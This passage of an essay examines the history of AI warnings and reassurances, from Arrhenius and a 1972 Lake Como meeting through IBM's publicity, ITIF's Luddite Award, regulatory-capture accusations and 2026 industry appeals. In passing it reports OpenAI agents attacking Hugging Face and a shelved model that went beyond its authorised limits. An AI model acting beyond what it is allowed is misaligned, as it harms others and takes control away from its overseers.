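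Sinick also found that a reassuring forecast can be dangerous. More than a century ago, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius worked out how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, but he expected the warming to benefit people. Hardly anyone acted on his forecast. If people had believed him and burned more coal to help others, Sinick points out, they would probably have done harm.

### The meeting at Lake Como

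People can also offer reassurance by saying that it is too early to worry. In June 1972, ten men from AI research and related industries met for five days at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie, who ran machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, organised it with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. McCarthy and researchers from IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi came. The only person without a technical background was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, who attended as a "lay assessor".

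The group imagined a wide range of dangers. Michie gave everyone a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, asking when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over". Their list of dangers included loss of control over systems too complex to understand, the transfer of decisions from people to machines, and cut-throat international competition. They also worried that machine intelligence would help political megalomaniacs, and that even democracies would use it to watch, persuade and coerce people.

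Powell thinks many of these predictions came true. She does not credit the group's technical expertise, because the harms came from neural networks, a method the group had not considered.

Yet they agreed to do almost nothing. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". In a statement they all signed, they recognised that computing and automation were having important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Michie later asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to arrange further meetings in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but none took place.

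Powell argues that the men were disingenuous in claiming it was too early, since they were speculating freely about the future. McCarthy, for example, expected AI itself to help people understand the consequences of different policies. She suspects that money was also part of the reason. James Lighthill was about to deliver his damaging review of British AI research, and Michie knew that it threatened his funding. In April 1971 Michie had planned a conference on the "social responsibility" of researchers that would concentrate on threats. By the time it met, the title referred to "social implications" and the agenda included benefits. The dates fit Powell's explanation, but she offers it cautiously, and Michie may also have thought that discussing both sides would be more useful.

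If she is right, the case is awkward for Samuel, who believed that warnings harmed science. Here the fear of losing science funding seems to have softened a warning.

The group had one respectable reason to wait, which was that precautions designed in 1972 for programs built from explicit rules might have been useless for neural networks. But some of the measures they discussed did not depend on how the AI was built. They considered monitoring access to large databases, and later that year Michie recommended auditing computer programs. Governments could have tried either at modest cost. The group mostly kept its list of dangers to itself, so we can't credit it with preventing any of them.

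### The appeals of 2026

In 2026, researchers and executives issued their warnings in public. These included an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on 12 September. It is far too soon to know whether either will prevent any harm, but readers can check whether anybody has acted on them.

The news agency ANI (2026) reported that Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace of frontier AI development needed managing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta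 implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An external auditor is fairly close to what Amodei had asked for. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It also doesn't slow AI development, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

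It is also hard to give the appeals the credit. OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people in Washington. The United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents on 25 September, after a summit between their presidents, which officials had presumably spent more than two weeks preparing. Amodei may have sped up some of this, but much of it could have happened without him.

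Less has followed in practice. Gizmodo (2026) reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It will be easy to check whether outside evaluators are working at the companies with real access, as promised. Coordination on pace is harder to find. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive's essay, and Google announced a new frontier model, initially with restricted access, the day after the accord. OpenAI did shelve a release that month, but it did so because the model had failed the company's own tests.

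## Who makes these charges, and what do they stand to gain?

Samuel worked for IBM when he answered Wiener in 1960, and IBM wanted people to feel comfortable with computers. That gave readers some reason to discount his answer, though it didn't make the answer wrong. It is harder to know how much to discount for commercial interest today, because some of the loudest warnings about AI come from companies that sell it.

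### What IBM told the public

IBM was reassuring people ten years before Wiener's article. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) describes the SSEC, an IBM calculator that filled a room at the company's Manhattan headquarters and cost $300 an hour to run. IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., said that "no machine can take the place of the scientist" and that the SSEC only gave scientists more time for creative thinking. The magazine called computers robots and explained that a robot "can do only what it's told".

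The same article shows why that was not very reassuring. One of the SSEC's jobs came from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and would take 150 hours. The machine was doing only what it was told, but IBM's own mathematicians could not work out what the job was for.

Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, describes how IBM also helped to sponsor *Desk Set*, a 1957 comedy in which an efficiency expert brings a computer into a broadcaster's reference library. The librarians, led by Katharine Hepburn, suspect that he wants their jobs. But the computer turns out to be easily confused. It goes haywire when a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and a hairpin fixes it. Ensmenger sees the sponsorship as part of a public relations campaign that began in the early 1950s. The campaign was self-serving, but he says that computers generally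 did not displace workers on a large scale in those years, so it was mostly accurate on that point.

By 1960 newspapers were printing reassurances from "IBM experts" under headlines about electronic brains. The Four Hundred claims that IBM needed to reassure frightened customers because orders for the 701 dried up after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. This can't be right, since IBM had announced the 701's replacement, the 704, in 1954, which gave customers an ordinary reason to stop ordering the old model.

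A computer company also has a reason to exaggerate, because it wants customers to think its machines are powerful as well as harmless. Ensmenger reports that by the late 1960s many businesses felt manufacturers, consultants and their own computer staff had oversold computers to them. In a 1968 survey only half of corporate users were convinced that their investment had paid off.

Samuel's comments to Burck in 1964, when Samuel was a consultant to IBM's director of research, read only partly like a sales pitch. He expected that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees, and he scoffed at the idea that the machines would have wills of their own. He also dismissed the chances of building an artificial brain, but he acknowledged that one might act independently of people, which a salesman would probably have left out.

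Other evidence also suggests that Samuel meant what he said. He still held much the same view in 1981, fifteen years after he had retired from IBM. IBM's sales line was already a respectable opinion among people who had nothing to sell and no reason to please the company. Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's computing laboratory, told The Saturday Evening Post that computers "can't think any more than a stone". IBM had built Aiken's first machine with him, but he and Watson had quarrelled bitterly over the credit. Time reported around 1950 that Aiken's side in the debate regarded computers as mere tools that did only what they were told.

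### What Wiener gave up

Wiener had helped to build weapons himself. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns at where a plane was about to be, and he proposed that the calculation include the pilot's probable evasive manoeuvres. After the war a researcher at a large aircraft company asked him for an account of some of this work, and Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels*. In 1947 he also refused to speak at a Harvard symposium on computing because the military was using the machines. He later turned down the company that asked him about automatic controls.

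Wiener lost money and standing through these refusals, and they rule out the simplest suspicion, that somebody was paying him for his warnings. He may still have had something to gain, because the warnings helped to make him famous, and a famous critic has some reason to keep finding things to criticise. According to Time, many of his colleagues accused him of sensationalism.

### The Luddite Award

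The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave an annual "Luddite Award" for the year's worst opposition to innovation. In January 2016 it announced that the winners were the "alarmists" who had said AI could doom humanity (ITIF, 2016). Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others had "done a disservice to the public" by demonizing AI, nearly the same words Samuel had used in his draft thirty-five years earlier.

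ITIF objected that alarm distracted people from the benefits of AI and could scare off the public and private investment on which progress depended. The winners received 27 per cent of a public vote on ten nominees, so most voters chose another nominee. The others included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that had banned red light cameras, and governments that had sided with taxi drivers against car-sharing. Such a varied list suggests that ITIF objected to nearly any restriction on a new technology. Technology companies are among the foundation's funders, and Silicon UK noted that it opposes policies that limit what companies may do.

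ITIF (2015) blamed opposition to innovation on "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology" when it announced the nominees. Neither explanation fits Musk very well, since Atkinson said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research. Atkinson also denied that Musk and Hawking were personally Luddites, and objected instead to the effect of their words on everyone else.

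Musk said AI could have "some scary outcomes" and that people should try to make sure the outcomes were good, according to Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite' for comparing artificial intelligence* (2015). WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016) found it odd that the award treated a man whose company was learning to reuse rockets as an enemy of progress. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the awards "dumb" and argued that not all innovation is good. It also recalled that the main award for 2014, a year before Musk was singled out, had gone to states that stopped Tesla from selling its cars directly to customers.

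Fortune (2023) defended the original Luddites, English textile workers skilled with the technology of their day. They objected to wealthy industrialists using machines to take away their way of life, not to machines themselves.

ITIF's prediction about investment has not held up. Investors put large sums into AI over the next decade. Some of that money went to OpenAI, which Musk and others founded partly because they feared what AI might do in the wrong hands. They founded it in December 2015, the same month ITIF announced its nominees.

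### Baptists, bootleggers and chips

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a fuller version of the charge in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a distinction from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling liquor on Sundays, Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers because they made money when the legal shops were closed. Andreessen thought the AI debate had Baptists who sincerely feared disaster and bootleggers who wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. He argued that the bootleggers tend to win, and that the result would be a few protected companies and a United States that might lose to China. He added that people whose salaries or grants depend on AI panic are probably bootleggers too.

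Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, which heavy regulation could hurt. By his own test he would count as an interested party.

Yann LeCun made a similar charge that October, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. If the fear-mongering succeeded, he said, "a small number of companies will control AI". Meta gave away its main models, so rules against open models would have hurt it. But LeCun had long believed in open research, and he repeated the charge in November 2025, as he was leaving the company. When a US senator reacted with alarm to an Anthropic report on AI-run hacking, LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". Freethink observes that experts like LeCun who push back get called corporate stooges, the same kind of dismissal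 they use against people who warn about AI.

When another researcher blamed big technology companies for the talk of extinction, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also made this charge on a podcast in January 2026. According to Wccftech's transcript, he said that "very well-respected people" had "done a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative", and that it was not helpful to people, the industry, society or governments. TechSpot reports that he thought it too simplistic to dismiss either side entirely. He was harsher about other chief executives who gave such warnings, calling their intentions "deeply conflicted", according to Briefly's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI doomerism has 'done a lot of damage'*.

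Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's most interesting argument was that pessimism frightens people away from investing in AI that would be safer as well as more useful. One reader of Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026) summarized his remarks as "It's not helpful to me to deny me more money." Huang's argument could be true of some investments, but Nvidia sells the chips most companies use to train AI, so it also profits from investment in unsafe AI.

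A few months later Huang was kinder about the warners' motives. Ma (2026) reports that in an interview around the end of April he said people warning of an AI apocalypse were trying to be helpful, but that their predictions would backfire. He alleged the same damage whether they had conflicts of interest or meant well, so that part of his case doesn't depend on their motives.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already answered such criticism in July 2025, when he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that being called a doomer made him angry. He said his father had died of a disease that became mostly curable a few years later, so he knew what was at stake if progress came too late. Amodei also has a business quarrel with Huang, because Amodei supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and those limits reduce Nvidia's sales.

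### Fear as a route to favourable rules

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, made the bluntest accusation. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his October 2025 post, in which he called Anthropic's conduct a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

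He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark had written that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", in a passage quoted by 404 Media. Clark also described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). His description of AI as a creature would have annoyed Samuel as much as Wiener's comparison of machines to a genie did.

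Regulatory capture means that an industry, or some of the companies in it, gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks had in mind the way compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million spends half. The big company might therefore welcome the rule despite the cost.

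According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. In a later statement quoted by Market Briefs, Amodei described the company's approach as making useful products and "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". He also said that startups are among Anthropic's customers and that the company would gain nothing by damaging them.

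California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic had endorsed, supports Amodei's case. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company trying to crush startups would be unlikely to choose a rule that spares nearly all of them. The law could still burden large rivals such as Meta, and Sacks could say that one state law encourages others that are less careful.

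People with stakes of their own resisted the calls of September 2026 for a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg had implied that no slowdown was needed, but Meta competes with the companies that were asking for one, and a common limit might keep it from overtaking them. Axios reported that President Trump rejected guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". CBS News later quoted him as saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Trump wants America to stay ahead of China, and any president benefits from a boom during his term. Neither man's reported comments offered evidence that the warnings do harm. KSAT reported that people from the AI companies and recent former employees took their worries to the New York City Council on 5 October.

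### Why sellers now warn

In 1960 the reassurance came from the company selling the machines, and the best-known warning came from a professor who had refused to work for such companies. Kahn (2024), in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, finds many of the same fears in Burck's article and in today's discussions, but notes that people at the forefront of AI development are now among those who say it could destroy humanity. Sellers still offer reassurance, Huang most prominently, but some, including Amodei and Sam Altman, now warn about products they are racing to build.

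People usually attribute this to sincere belief, advertising, or a wish for rules that hurt rivals. A company can have all three motives at once, but each should leave different evidence.

One way to test whether a warning is sincere is to check what the person said in private and before they had anything to sell. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an email to Musk that May, which a lawsuit later made public, he doubted that anyone could stop people from developing AI and thought that somebody other than Google should develop it first. So he seems to have meant the warning, even though he already had a motive to compete and his reasoning was convenient for someone about to found an AI company.

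Sincere people should also be willing to make sacrifices for what they say. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Cases like his and Hinton's are good evidence that some insiders believe the warnings, but weaker evidence about what the executives who stay believe.

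The advertising explanation is that companies warn about their products because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. Andreessen quoted John von Neumann's remark about J. Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." People often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in February 2019 for fear of misuse. The decision got the company a lot of publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the model was weak by today's standards. But OpenAI could not have known how people would use it, so the episode fits honest caution about as well as hype.

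If alarm about AI is advertising, it should be vague about defects and should not reduce the company's sales. Much of the talk about superintelligence easily fits that description. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve a release because the model went beyond its authorised limits does not, since few customers want an assistant that does things they haven't allowed. Fear of lawsuits could also explain that decision.

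If companies wanted regulation to hurt their rivals, we would expect them to lobby for strict rules in private as well as in public, but OpenAI's record doesn't fit that pattern. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The next year it opposed a California safety bill. This suggests OpenAI's public enthusiasm for regulation was partly for show, but not that it wanted heavy rules to keep competitors out. Anthropic, which has supported more regulation, fits the theory better, though the revenue threshold in the California law counts against the theory.

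On this evidence, many of the warnings were probably sincere at first. Commercial motives are more likely to influence when companies repeat them and what the companies ask for. We would learn more from internal emails about planned warnings, especially if they showed staff choosing which dangers to mention for their effect on investors or legislators.

### When a motive matters

Other people can check the reasons offered for an argument, so its soundness doesn't depend on who made it. Wiener's point about war games with the wrong rules would be just as true if a rival of IBM had paid him to make it. Samuel's reply had real weaknesses, but IBM's interest in selling computers was not one of them. When Andreessen or Huang says that warnings do damage, the proper response is to look for evidence that they do.

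Testimony is different because we accept it on the speaker's word, so it matters how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. The table uses invented numbers for a reader who initially thinks a new system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe.

| Speaker and statement | Chance of the statement if the system is dangerous | Chance if it is safe | Reader's new estimate that it is dangerous |
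|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert says it is dangerous | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Seller who gains from reassurance says it is safe | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Seller who gains from reassurance says it is dangerous | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Seller who gains from alarm says it is dangerous | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The seller's reassurance moves the reader's estimate only from 50 to 46 per cent, because he would probably have said the same thing anyway. A warning from him would be nearly as strong evidence as one from the independent expert. American courts reason similarly when they admit some hearsay because the statement went against the speaker's own interest. A warning from IBM in 1960 would have been remarkable because it would have gone against the company's interest.

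However, if alarm is good for business, a seller's warning is very weak evidence of danger. So readers who disagree about why Anthropic issues warnings can reasonably disagree about how seriously to take them. There is the same reason to doubt safety researchers whose grants depend on people being worried, as Andreessen said, and investors like him whose returns depend on people being calm.

Discounting a claim because its maker stands to gain matters most when outsiders can't check the claim. Anyone can work through Wiener's war-game example, but people outside OpenAI mostly have to take the company's word that the shelved model failed its tests.
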